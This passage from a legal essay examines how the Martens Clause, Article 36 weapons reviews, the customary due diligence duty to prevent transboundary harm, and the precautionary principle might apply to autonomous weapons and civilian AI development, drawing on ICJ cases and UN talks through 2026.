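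Two American military lawyers, Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, replied in *"Out of the Loop"* (2013) to earlier versions of the argument. They read the clause as a safeguard for gaps in the law, not as a further test for every weapon. Treaties and custom already ban weapons that are indiscriminate by nature and require attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters, take precautions, and avoid civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage. Schmitt and Thurnher concluded that an autonomous weapon that satisfied all these rules would be very unlikely to breach the clause.

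The clause's scope depends on what it means for a treaty to "cover" a case. If a general rule is enough, the clause almost never applies, because the rules on distinction and proportionality already cover every weapon. Nearly every new weapon falls under the clause if only a specific rule counts. The ICJ's opinion suggests an answer between the two, since the judges applied the general rules to nuclear weapons and still mentioned the clause in support.

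Older weapons also pose a problem for the dignity argument. A landmine kills whoever steps on it, without compassion or judgment, and most states came to regard anti-personnel mines as inhumane. But they banned them through a treaty in 1997, and states outside the treaty do not accept that the Martens Clause binds them to the same ban. Similarly, appeals to public conscience helped the campaign against blinding laser weapons, which led to a treaty protocol in 1995. In both cases humanitarian feeling gave states a reason to make new law, but it is hard to show that it had already made the weapons illegal before the treaties.

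Staiano makes a more modest argument about a different use of AI, decision-support systems, which analyse large amounts of data and recommend targets to people who make the final choice. People tend to trust a machine's assessment, a problem known as automation bias, so human control may be only nominal. She cites press reports from 2024 that Israeli forces had relied almost uncritically on a system that marked 37,000 Palestinians as possible targets. The Israeli military disputed that account.

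She starts with Article 35 of Protocol I, under which the choice of weapons and methods of war is "not unlimited". She infers from it a general principle that armies must balance military necessity against humanity, and uses the Martens Clause to justify this inference. She then treats decision-support systems as a method of warfare and applies the principle to them. In her view, a state assessing such a system should check whether people keep meaningful control over its recommendations, whether the algorithms have enough safeguards and whether someone corrects known errors.

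Staiano's approach is closer to what courts have done than a ban based on the Martens Clause alone. Its weak point is the last step, because "balance necessity and humanity" does not specify how much human control is enough, so two careful governments could reach different answers. Staiano calls the approach "merely a stopgap measure" until states agree on a treaty.

### How to measure public conscience

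Surveys are an obvious way to gauge public conscience. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, commissioned several from the polling company Ipsos. The late 2018 survey covered nearly 19,000 adults in 26 countries. Ipsos told them that the United Nations was reviewing the strategic, legal and moral implications of systems that select and attack targets without human intervention, unlike today's drones, and asked how they felt about the use of such weapons in war. On average, 61 per cent opposed it, 22 per cent supported it and 17 per cent were unsure. Two-thirds of the opponents said that these weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill. Similar surveys found 56 per cent opposed in 23 countries in 2017 and about three in five opposed in 28 countries in 2020.

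In 2018, majorities also opposed these weapons in countries whose governments resist a ban, with 52 per cent opposed in the United States and 59 per cent in Russia.

In *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016), the American political scientist Michael Horowitz tested how firm such views are with two survey experiments that randomly assigned Americans to different scenarios. Support for developing autonomous weapons rose significantly when respondents read that other countries or armed groups were developing them. Respondents also became much more willing to use the weapons when this would protect American troops. Ondřej Rosendorf and colleagues later found in another experiment that Americans' attitudes depended heavily on whether they believed the machines made more mistakes than human operators.

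These results are compatible because the surveys measured different things. Ipsos measured a first reaction to an unfamiliar weapon, using a question that described no enemy and no disadvantage to giving the weapon up. The question also mentioned a UN review of moral implications, which may have encouraged some people to object. Horowitz measured what people would accept when refusing the weapon had a disadvantage. His respondents were all American, so his findings are little evidence of opinion in countries more likely to face such weapons than to own them.

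A "dictate" of public conscience presumably means a settled conviction that something is wrong even when it is useful, and neither Horowitz's kind of survey nor Ipsos's measures that well. Horowitz's results should not be treated as the truer measure, because people under threat will approve of a great deal. In an experiment by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino (2017), about 60 per cent of Americans approved of a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians if it saved 20,000 American soldiers. If answers like that defined public conscience, the clause would permit what the law of war exists to prevent.

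Judge Shahabuddeen preferred authoritative sources, especially UN General Assembly resolutions. The Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons are less demanding than campaigners would like. Its *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) affirms that international law, including humanitarian law and human rights law, applies to these weapons. In November 2025, 156 states voted for the text in the Assembly's disarmament committee. Stop Killer Robots (2025) called it "a modest approach" and regretted that it did not demand treaty negotiations.

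Governments have also adopted voluntary principles on military AI. *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law* (Liivoja, 2025) compares seven sets, including those of the United States, the United Kingdom and NATO, and a political declaration endorsed by about 60 states. Most sets call for human responsibility, reliability and a way to trace what a system did. The principles are poor evidence of a moral prohibition, since they are written for armies that will use AI. Liivoja also finds that the label "ethical" does not seem to refer to any coherent ethical theory, and that some of the principles are closer to prudence.

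Relying on government statements makes public conscience easier to identify, but lawyers already use similar evidence to prove customary international law. The Martens Clause then adds something only if judges accept the Kupreškić approach and let strong statements make up for limited state practice.

### Weapons reviews

Most disputes about the clause never reach a court. Government lawyers are more likely than judges to apply it, and they would do so when an army wants a new weapon. Article 36 of Protocol I requires each party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". More than 170 states are parties to the protocol. The United States, Israel and Turkey are not, although the United States reviews its weapons under its own policy.

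A reviewer normally starts with the weapon's design and intended use, then checks whether a treaty bans it outright. The reviewer next applies the general prohibitions on weapons that are indiscriminate or cause unnecessary suffering. The ICRC's 2006 guide to reviews adds the Martens Clause for weapons that the other rules do not cover. The reviewer can approve the weapon, reject it or limit how the army may use it.

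Suppose an army is considering a drone that recognises military vehicles reliably in clear weather but makes frequent mistakes in smoke. The ban on indiscriminate weapons sets no maximum error rate. A lawyer who treats the Martens Clause as a reminder would look for state practice on acceptable error and probably find very little. A lawyer who treats it as a guide would resolve the doubt in favour of civilians, for instance by approving the drone only for areas without civilians. A lawyer who treats it as an independent prohibition could reject the drone even if it never made a mistake.

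Staiano reports that Australia is one of the few states to name humanity and public conscience explicitly among its review criteria, but that it told the UN talks in 2018 that both must be understood narrowly, as preserving customary law. Another writer she cites treats them as ethical and policy considerations outside the law. A state can also go beyond its legal duties without mentioning the clause. According to Liivoja, British defence instructions require officials to identify everyone whom a military AI system affects, including the targets of an attack, and to assess its impact on them, which he considers well beyond what the law demands.

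AI makes the reviews harder because software changes after approval, so a review of the original version may soon be out of date. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), therefore asked states to review later modifications that significantly affect how a system selects or attacks targets.

It can also be unclear what counts as the weapon. In September 2026 the group agreed to characterise an autonomous weapon as weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target. Aurel Sari pointed out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that this could include even a sensor or data-processing system that might feed into an attack. Such a component could then need its own Article 36 review, though he found it unclear whether the group intended this.

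The greater weakness is that states review their own weapons. They seldom publish the results, and no outside body checks them. Staiano notes that parties do not apply Article 36 uniformly and that few have argued for including AI in general. The 2025 draft provided only that states "should" conduct reviews of autonomous weapons, in addition to their legal obligations. Stop Killer Robots (2026) objected to this wording and reminded delegates that Article 36 already requires weapons reviews. The clause can therefore influence a weapon at an early stage only if the government seeking the weapon applies the clause in its review.

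### The UN talks up to November 2026

The expert group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The convention restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, and its preamble includes the Martens Clause. States have discussed autonomous weapons under the convention since 2014. In 2023 they asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus, without deciding whether that instrument would be binding.

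The draft of December 2025 restated the Martens Clause almost word for word. The group had provisionally reached consensus on its text, though no part would be final until everything was agreed. This suggests that governments disagree about what follows from the clause but do not seriously dispute that it applies to autonomous weapons.

The group's final report, adopted on 4 September 2026, affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, and it includes restrictions on systems that cannot comply. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) recounts that Russia, the United States and others insisted on weakening the report. The final version dropped a reference to ethical considerations, along with requirements on predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and narrowed its scope from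 international law as a whole to humanitarian law. The loss of the ethical reference is awkward for anyone relying on public conscience, though it does not change the clause in existing treaties.

Turkey agreed to the report conditionally. According to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations, its delegate said that the report created no new obligations and that joining the consensus did not mean accepting the report's wording as settled customary law. Such statements make it harder to use the report later as proof of custom, which would be needed if the clause were read as a reminder.

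States still disagreed mainly about whether existing law is sufficient. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records a preparatory meeting that month at which Russia accepted that humanitarian law fully applies to weapons with AI but saw no convincing reason for additional restrictions. Russia thought each state should decide which forms of human control to use. Austria wanted to negotiate a protocol, partly because different national interpretations could undermine the law.

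The ICRC also wants new rules. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because the ICRC could hardly imagine realistic combat in which they would not create a significant risk of violations. A machine might attack a soldier who is wounded or trying to surrender. The paper also proposed that other autonomous weapons target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus carrying troops may be a lawful target, but it may be carrying civilians again by the time the weapon strikes. The ICRC described these rules as additional to existing humanitarian law, which suggests that even the organisation most closely associated with the Martens Clause does not rely on it to supply such a ban now.

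The parties to the convention met in Geneva for their review conference in November 2026. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count at the midpoint. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), that figure includes states that are only open to negotiating. The convention works by consensus, so a single party can block a decision.

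*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a critical account by a treaty supporter, describes the last night of bargaining. By about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions. An hour and a half later, the text said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions or restrictions.

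The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether to make it a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. JURIST reports that the Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, defended this as a significant step forward after more than ten years of talks. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Thöni has a point, since states had never before agreed to draft an instrument on these weapons. But any party can still block the final text or keep it non-binding, so a treaty from this forum by the end of 2028 looks unlikely.

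### Outside armed conflict

The clause's main limit is that it belongs to treaties on armed conflict and protects only people caught up in one. Human rights law governs the case if police use an autonomous weapon against a crowd in peacetime. The Martens Clause also does not apply if a company's AI model breaks into a foreign hospital's computers outside an armed conflict, however strongly the public objects.

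The Martens Clause mostly does not cover civilian AI development, for the same reason. Article 36 does apply in peacetime and as early as the research stage, but it binds the state that wants a weapon, so a commercial model needs no review until an army takes an interest in it. A defence ministry that plans to use the model for choosing targets may have to review it, and may ask the developer for test results. The developer has no duty under the article, although its staff could face criminal liability if they knowingly helped to commit war crimes.

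## Due diligence: the duty to prevent harm to other states

The customary duty to prevent harm to other states applies in peacetime and covers what private companies do, which makes it better suited to civilian AI than the Martens Clause. A state meets the duty by acting with due diligence, even if the harm occurs. But the decisions defining the duty mostly concern ships, mines, fumes and rivers, and lawyers disagree about how far it extends beyond them.

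### From a warship to a smelter

Ridings's *La diligence due en droit international* traces due diligence to nineteenth-century disputes about neutrality in war and the protection of foreigners. The best-known dispute arose during the American Civil War, when Britain was neutral and was not supposed to let either side equip warships in its ports. In 1862 a private shipyard near Liverpool was completing a steamer for the Confederacy. The American minister in London sent the British government evidence of the ship's purpose, but officials were slow to decide whether they could seize it, and it sailed before the order to stop it arrived. It took on guns in the Azores and, as the *Alabama*, captured or destroyed more than sixty merchant ships.

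In 1871 the two governments agreed to arbitrate under a rule that a neutral state must use "due diligence" to prevent such ships from being fitted out, but they disagreed about what the phrase meant. According to the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001), Britain defined it as the care that governments "ordinarily employ in their domestic concerns". The United States wanted diligence in proportion to the importance of the matter and the strength of the state. The arbitrators seem to have preferred the American definition, and in 1872 they held Britain responsible and ordered it to pay $15.5 million.

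The arbitrators also criticised Britain for measuring its duty by the powers its own law gave to officials. They said a neutral state with inadequate laws has to amend them. On that reasoning, a government that hosts AI developers cannot excuse its inaction by saying that its parliament has passed no AI statute. But the arbitrators took their rule from a treaty on neutrality, so the case is better authority for the standard of care than for the existence of a general duty.

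The Trail Smelter case extended the duty to industry. A smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, stood about eleven kilometres from the American border, and its sulphur dioxide damaged crops and trees in Washington state. In 1941 an arbitral tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or permit others to use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state. The injury had to be serious and the evidence "clear and convincing". The arbitrators reasoned partly by analogy from the United States Supreme Court's decisions in pollution disputes between American states.

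The arbitrators then set emission limits for the smelter that varied with the season and the weather, and required instruments to measure the emissions. The duty can therefore involve detailed technical regulation of a single private plant. However, Canada had agreed in advance to pay for the damage the tribunal found, so the arbitrators did not have to decide how much care would have been enough.

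### Knowledge and the power to act

In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than forty sailors died. The ICJ could not establish who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible for failing to warn the ships. The judges wrote that every state has a duty not to knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate another state's rights.

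The judges inferred Albania's knowledge from the circumstances rather than presuming that a state knows everything that happens on its territory. Albania kept a close watch on the channel, and experts found that lookouts on the coast would have noticed anyone laying mines. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), draws two conditions from the judgment. The state must know of the potential harm, and reasonable action on its part must have a real chance of preventing or reducing that harm. The ICJ later applied similar reasoning to Iran, which knew of the attacks on American diplomats in Tehran in 1979 and had the means to protect them.

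A state may also have to act against harm outside its territory if it has influence over the people causing it. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica. In its 2007 Bosnian Genocide judgment, the ICJ found that Serbia had not committed the genocide but had breached its duty under the Genocide Convention to prevent it. The court assessed Serbia's capacity to influence the killers by looking at geographical distance and at political, military and financial links. Serbia had supported the Bosnian Serb army for years. It could not defend itself by arguing that its efforts would have failed, because several states acting together might have succeeded.

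The judges warned that they were not laying down a rule for every duty to prevent harm. Lawyers have still used the judgment widely, and the ICJ itself quoted the judgment's description of the required effort in its 2025 climate opinion. A state must "employ all means reasonably available" to prevent the harm, but it does not have to succeed.

### Assessing a risk before taking it

In the Pulp Mills case, Argentina complained that Uruguay had authorised mills on the river between the two countries, including one built by a Finnish company. In 2010 the ICJ found no conclusive evidence that this mill had polluted the river. But it found that Uruguay had breached a 1975 treaty on the river by authorising the works without notifying Argentina in the way the treaty required.

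The judgment made due diligence more specific in two ways. The judges held that a state must pass suitable rules, enforce them with "a certain level of vigilance" and supervise private operators. They also held that general international law now requires an environmental impact assessment before an industrial activity that may cause significant harm across a border. They left the content of the assessment to each state's own law, which gives a careless government some room to do an inadequate one.

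In December 2015 the ICJ set out these duties in sequence in a judgment on two joined cases between Costa Rica and Nicaragua. Nicaragua had dredged the San Juan River, and Costa Rica had built a road along its bank. The court held that before starting such a project, a state must check whether the project risks significant harm to another state. If it does, the state must carry out a full assessment. If the assessment confirms the risk, the state must notify the other state and consult it in good faith where that is necessary to find ways of reducing the risk.

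Nicaragua's dredging carried no risk of significant harm to Costa Rica, so it did not need a full environmental assessment. Costa Rica's road did carry a risk of significant harm to Nicaragua, but Costa Rica assessed it only after construction began. The judges rejected Costa Rica's argument that an emergency excused this. Nicaragua could not prove significant harm, because the road had added at most about 2 per cent to the river's sediment, but the judges still found a breach. This could matter a great deal for AI, because it is usually easier to show that a government made no assessment than to trace damage abroad to a particular model.

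### The climate opinion of 2025

The ICJ gave its fullest account of the duty in July 2025, in an advisory opinion on climate change. The General Assembly had requested the opinion after a campaign by law students and Vanuatu. Although the unanimous opinion is not binding, Foster (2025), in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, expects it to have significant effect.

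The court applied the duty to the climate, rejecting some governments' argument that it covers only direct harm, such as smoke crossing a border, and not a global process to which every country contributes. It had already recognised in its 1996 nuclear weapons opinion that states must respect the environment beyond any state's territory. As Foster explains, even an activity that is "insignificant in isolation" can engage the duty if it adds to a serious combined risk.

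In the text published by the United Nations, the judges called the due diligence standard for the climate "stringent". A state must take appropriate measures to the best of its ability, using scientific information and following relevant international rules and standards. It must also assess risks and, where appropriate, notify and consult other states. Verfassungsblog's *Doing the Utmost* (2025) adds that states must actively seek out scientific information, and that the due diligence standard can become more demanding as knowledge improves. The relevant international standards need not be binding, so they could include soft law on AI.

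Foster describes the duty to regulate private actors as the "golden thread" running through the opinion. A state may be responsible, for example, if it fails to pass the laws needed to limit emissions by companies under its jurisdiction. Verfassungsblog explains that this does not require attribution, the legal test for treating a company's act as the act of a state, because the state is responsible for its own failure to regulate. By the same reasoning, a state could be responsible for supervising an AI developer too little, even if the developer did not act for the government.

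The reasoning on cumulative harm could also be useful. If many AI systems each commit small frauds against people in another country, no single system may cause significant harm, but together they might. It is less clear that the "stringent" standard would apply to AI. The judges chose it because they regarded the risk to the climate as "indisputably established", relying on assessments by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose summaries governments approve line by line. They could also measure states' efforts against the Paris Agreement's goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C. Scientists have not reached comparable agreement on the dangers of AI, and no widely ratified treaty sets a similar goal. A court might therefore reserve the stringent standard for AI risks that tests have demonstrated, and apply an ordinary standard to more speculative risks.

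### A risk of significant harm

To apply these decisions to AI, a lawyer has to show that there was a risk of significant harm and that the state knew of it, could act and failed to take reasonable measures. The earlier example of State A, which hosts the training of a model that can exploit flaws in State B's power grid software, illustrates each element.

The 2001 Articles on Prevention are the usual starting point for defining the risk. They are not a treaty, and the General Assembly only "took note" of them (Pemmaraju 2023, *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*), although parts of them reflect customary law. They define risk by combining the probability of an accident with the size of the harm. The definition covers a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm. It excludes a very low probability of harm that would be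 significant but not disastrous.

"Significant" harm is more than detectable but need not be serious or substantial. It must have a real and measurable effect on something like health, industry or property. A long blackout in B would easily qualify, so even a small chance that someone will use the model to cause one could be enough. The risk is objective, so it exists if a properly informed observer would have recognised it, even if the developer did not. A risk can also appear later, as when an earthquake makes a safe reservoir dangerous. A model that seemed harmless at release might become risky once users connect it to new tools.

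The International Law Commission decided against listing hazardous activities, partly because technology would soon make the list out of date. But the Articles are very difficult to apply to AI because they cover only harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences", a phrase the Commission chose mainly to exclude harm from monetary and similar policies. The activity must have a physical quality, and the harm must result from that quality. In the Commission's example of a weapons store, the Articles cover the risk that the explosives will blow up by accident, but not the risk that someone will use the weapons in a war.

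The Articles would clearly cover a data centre that leaked toxic coolant into a river. They probably do not cover a blackout that someone causes with an AI model, because although the harm is physical, it results from the instructions the model sends and not from any physical property of the place where it runs. They almost certainly do not cover the theft of private data or a disinformation campaign.

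Coco and Dias (2024), in *‘Handle with Care’*, argue that the customary duty is wider than the Articles. They write that states have applied it to some non-physical harm, such as anxiety about a nuclear accident and the cost of relocating people. These examples are rather weak support, because both harms arise from a physical danger. Coco and Dias also quote the Commission's first special rapporteur on the subject, who said he did not intend to limit the subject to ecological questions. His statement supports including harm outside the environment, but in the same sentence he described the subject as "activities involving the physical uses of territory".

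### What the state knows or should know

State B could instead rely on the Corfu Channel judgment, which Coco and Dias treat as the source of a separate duty. That duty covers acts contrary to the rights of other states, whether or not they have physical consequences or meet a threshold of significant harm. Shutting down B's power grid would very likely be such an act. But B would have to show that A knew, or should have known, that such an act was coming from its territory.

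Coco and Dias argue that AI is well known to fail in situations it was not trained for, so a state should expect harm whenever a company uses it in one. Their example is a state that lets its companies use facial recognition on foreign ethnic groups whose faces the software was not trained to recognise. On this argument, it is fairly easy to prove that a state should have foreseen the harm.

Treating a general awareness that AI makes mistakes as knowledge seems to stretch the judgment. The judges asked whether Albania knew about a particular minefield, not whether it knew that mines were dangerous. If general awareness were enough, the knowledge requirement would exclude very few cases. The argument is more persuasive for the duty to prevent significant harm, which depends on whether a risk objectively exists. The International Law Commission adds that a state must keep looking for activities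 that carry such a risk, so A cannot excuse itself by never asking what its developers are building.

A's knowledge would be much easier to prove if a developer had told the government that its model exploited grid software in a test, or if B had sent a warning with technical details. The American minister's letters about the Alabama made Britain's knowledge easier to prove in the same way.

### Capacity and control

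The International Law Commission presumes that a state has jurisdiction over activities on its territory. AI often involves several territories. For example, a developer may have its headquarters in State A and train its model in a data centre in State C. The Commission says that when several states have jurisdiction, each must meet the duty, and they should act jointly when appropriate. State A could require the developer to test the model, while State C could inspect the data centre and set rules for its security.

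State A can also lose control of a model. While the model's weights, the numerical values it learned in training, stay on the developer's servers, A can order the company to restrict access or shut the model down. Once the developer publishes the weights, people abroad can run copies that A cannot recall. A's duty to use the means it has would therefore require most of the effort before publication, though A could still warn other states afterward and help them repair vulnerable software.

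Less capable states have to do less, but they are not exempt. Coco and Dias note that every state must acquire the minimum government machinery the duty requires. Under the climate opinion, the diligence a state owes grows with its capacity. A small country that rents land to a foreign data centre may not have the staff to evaluate a frontier model. The few governments with specialised AI testing institutes would find it harder to plead ignorance, so a government can, awkwardly, increase its legal exposure by building expertise. The duty to keep looking for risks reduces this problem, since a rich state that chose not to build such an institute could still be at fault.

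The Bosnian Genocide judgment is weak authority for a duty to police foreign AI companies. It might suggest that influence is enough to create a duty to prevent harm, even without territorial control. A state that supplies advanced chips to a foreign developer might then have to use its leverage to prevent harm. But the case concerned genocide and close military ties, and the judges warned against generalising from it.

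### Reasonable measures

Regulation is the most basic way for a state to exercise due diligence. The International Law Commission expects states to adopt laws that incorporate accepted international standards, and the Articles require hazardous activities to have the state's prior authorisation. After a fire at a Sandoz warehouse near Basel sent chemicals into the Rhine in 1986, the Swiss government acknowledged, according to the Commission, that it had not exercised due diligence in regulating its pharmaceutical industry. A state that hosts AI developers could similarly be at fault for having no rules on dangerous models, even if the developers broke no law.

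The state must also enforce its rules. Under the reasoning in Pulp Mills, a statute requiring developers to test their models would not be enough if no official read the results. A careful government would probably need the power to demand documents, inspect security and order a company to delay a release. International law does not yet establish that due diligence requires these powers over AI. A claimant would have to show that the powers were reasonable for that state, given the danger and the means available.

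Coco and Dias propose impact assessments that cover an AI system from its design to its use. The assessment would examine the training data, the system's accuracy, its behaviour in unexpected situations and whether people can explain its decisions. If they cannot, Coco and Dias think states should avoid machine learning and perhaps return to older programs that follow explicit rules. That restriction, drafted in 2021, would now rule out most of the AI that people use. Impact assessments have better legal support, though the ICJ has so far required them only for environmental risks. A court would have to extend the rule by analogy to apply it to cyberattacks or fraud.

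If the assessment confirms a serious risk, A should notify and consult B. Under the Articles, A provides the available technical information and normally waits up to six months for a reply before deciding whether to authorise the activity. B can take part in managing the risk but cannot veto the project. Article 14 lets A withhold information vital to its national security or to protecting industrial secrets, as long as it cooperates in good faith and shares what it can. For AI, this exception could cover most of what B would want to know, because a model's hacking abilities may be both a trade secret and a matter of national security.

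The procedure also assumes that A can identify the countries at risk. A smelter's fumes reach one neighbour, but a general-purpose model could affect every country that uses the same software. Six months is also a long time in AI development. A could reasonably fulfil the rule's purpose by publishing a summary of the risk for all governments and privately warning those whose systems are vulnerable.

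The care a state must take depends on the danger. The Commission's commentary, as quoted by Coco and Dias, states that "the higher the degree of inadmissible harm", the greater the duty of care. Foster finds that the standard in the climate opinion likewise rises with the probability and seriousness of the harm. A 2011 opinion on seabed mining also required more diligence for riskier activities. A government therefore need not test every translation program, but for a model that can attack power grids, it might have to require independent testing, strong protection against theft and a plan for warning other states.

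A is not automatically liable when AI in its territory causes harm abroad. The duty is an obligation of conduct, so a state that took every reasonable measure has met it even if harm occurs. Coco and Dias go too far when they write that states are liable for "any use of AI in their territory" that causes significant harm abroad. They treat the duty as breached when harm occurs and the state does not compensate the victim, which is hard to reconcile with this standard. Their view also fits badly with the 2015 finding that Costa Rica breached the duty by failing to assess a risk, although nobody had proved significant harm.

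### Whether the duty is general

In *The Role of Due Diligence in International Law* (2019), Neil McDonald argued that there is no general, free-standing obligation of due diligence. A lawyer must find a specific rule that requires a state to be diligent, such as the duty to prevent genocide or marine pollution, and the standard of diligence depends on that rule.

Coco and Dias also describe due diligence as a standard that belongs to other duties, which they call a "patchwork". But they believe that two of these duties, the Corfu Channel duty and the duty to prevent significant harm, apply in every field unless a more specific rule displaces them. The disagreement is therefore about whether any duty applies that widely.

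If McDonald is right, State B has to find one of the few rules that specifically cover its problem. The constitution of the International Telecommunication Union deals with electrical equipment that disrupts other countries' telecommunications, but its drafters were almost certainly not thinking about software that attacks a power grid. Human rights law requires states to protect people from companies, but mainly people within their own jurisdiction, and State B's citizens are usually outside State A's. Coco and Dias suggest that this duty may extend abroad where a state controls whether people there can enjoy their rights, but this is not settled law.

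Corfu Channel is still the best evidence for a general duty, because the case had nothing to do with the environment and the ICJ described the duty as one of several "general and well-recognized" principles. The climate opinion adds some support. When summarising governments' arguments, the judges referred to the "general nature of the no harm principle", from which they said the ICJ had derived the environmental duty. But they did not need to decide how far that principle reaches, and their conclusion concerns environmental harm. According to Verfassungsblog, the opinion confirms that due diligence "does not exist independently" and always needs a main obligation to attach to.

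This supports McDonald on the nature of due diligence but does not refute Coco and Dias, because the Corfu Channel duty could be that main obligation. On present evidence, a state probably must act when it knows that someone on its territory is using AI to violate another state's rights. It is much less certain that a state must license, assess and monitor AI development in advance to prevent non-environmental harm. That broader duty would be more useful, because a government may learn of an attack too late to stop it.

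### The International Law Commission's new project

In May 2025 the International Law Commission formally took up the subject of due diligence and appointed Penelope Ridings of New Zealand as special rapporteur, the member who leads the research and drafts proposals. Her 2024 outline for the project mentioned the development of artificial intelligence among the new fields where due diligence is relevant. The Commission's *Due diligence in international law* describes the project as work in progress.

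Ridings's introductory first report, dated 4 March 2026, reviews the history of due diligence and identifies issues for later study without proposing rules. In a lecture published by the LCIL International Law Centre Podcast, she treats the ICJ's climate opinion as pivotal. The opinion can be read either as leaving room for a general customary duty not to harm the rights and interests of other states, or as confining due diligence to a standard attached to other obligations.

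Members debated the report in July. Oyarzábal (2026), in *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence*, warned against using environmental law as a template for all other fields, because some of its elements may be distorted when applied elsewhere. He recalled that a study group of the International Law Association, a private body of lawyers, had stopped its work on the subject because it lacked a method that worked across different fields.

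He suggested treating the no-harm rule as the broad foundation and due diligence as the standard for judging compliance. The prevention principle would develop the no-harm rule for the environment, with its threshold of significant harm and its impact assessments. This would clear up much of the terminology. For AI, however, it would leave a large gap, because the no-harm rule has little detail and the detailed prevention duties apply only to the environment. It would still be unclear which assessments and warnings a state owes when the danger comes from software.

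Oyarzábal also wanted the next report to clarify how the duties of states relate to those of private companies, and to examine what a state "ought to have known", since others can expect a state to know more as technology improves. Both questions are central to AI. The Commission may take a long time to answer them, because its recent project on general principles lasted eight years. Any conclusions it reaches on due diligence would not bind states.

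## Precaution: acting before the harm is proved

Due diligence requires a state to respond to risks it knows or should know about. But scientists sometimes disagree about whether a danger exists, and by the time they agree it may be too late to prevent the harm. Small island states faced this problem in the climate negotiations of the early 1990s, when the evidence that people were warming the planet was weaker than it is today. In a 1991 speech that Druzin and colleagues quote, Vanuatu's ambassador said "The proof, we fear, will kill us" to explain why these states could not wait for conclusive proof.

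Precaution emerged in environmental law in the 1980s and later spread to food safety, chemicals and biotechnology. Lawyers disagree about whether it extends to AI, partly because they use the word for several different claims.

### Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration

The best-known wording is Principle 15 of the United Nations' 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. States are to apply the precautionary approach widely, "according to their capabilities". Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", they may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation". The declaration is soft law, but many treaties have copied or adapted this wording.

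"Serious or irreversible" damage is a higher threshold than the "significant" harm that triggers the duty to prevent harm to other states. Human extinction would meet it, and so would a long failure of a national power grid, but a chatbot's wrong answers about train times would not. Publishing a model's weights is harder to classify. The step is irreversible because nobody can recall the copies, but the principle is about irreversible damage, and publication may turn out to cause none.

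Principle 15 also sets no minimum level of evidence for when it applies, although a state cannot wait for "full" certainty. Someone can imagine a disaster from almost any new technology, so courts have had to set a minimum to keep the principle from covering nearly everything.

Principle 15 removes one excuse for inaction but doesn't specify what a state must do. A government that postponed AI rules because experts disagree about the danger would be acting against the principle, but one that postponed them to spend the money on hospitals would not, at least on a literal reading.

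Any measures must also be cost-effective, meaning that they achieve their goal at the lowest cost. For example, if strict security rules would prevent the theft of a dangerous model as well as a ban on training it, and cost less, a government should choose the rules. A cost-benefit analysis would also consider whether the goal is worth the expense. Druzin and colleagues stress this difference because critics of AI regulation often argue that its costs outweigh its benefits. The European Commission took a middle position in 2000. It wanted officials to examine the costs and benefits of acting, but wrote that their decision "cannot be reduced to an economic cost-benefit analysis".

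Principle 15 mentions only environmental damage. Anyone who applies it to AI has to show that later practice has extended precaution to other kinds of harm.

### Weak, permissive and strong versions

The weak version of precaution is the one in Principle 15, that uncertainty does not excuse delay.

Under the permissive version of the precautionary principle, a state may restrict an activity before the science is settled. This is useful mainly as a defence. Suppose a country bans a foreign AI model because some experts think it unsafe, and the developer's home state complains that the ban breaks a trade agreement. The first country could reply that it was entitled to act on incomplete evidence. But the permissive version would not help anyone who wanted to force a government to regulate.

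The strong version reverses the burden of proof, so anyone who wants to carry out a risky activity must first show that it is safe. Many countries already apply this rule to new medicines. The UN General Assembly's World Charter for Nature (1982) applied it to the environment: "where potential adverse effects are not fully understood, the activities should not proceed". Under a 1992 treaty on the north-east Atlantic, states that wanted to keep the option of dumping certain radioactive waste at sea had to report studies showing that it would be harmless.

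Druzin and colleagues want to apply the strong version to AI developers, although they concede that it does not yet have enough international support. They borrow a good argument from Judge Christopher Weeramantry, who dissented in a 1995 case about French nuclear tests. He pointed out that the party creating a danger often holds most of the information about it. AI developers likewise know far more about their unreleased models than any foreign government does.

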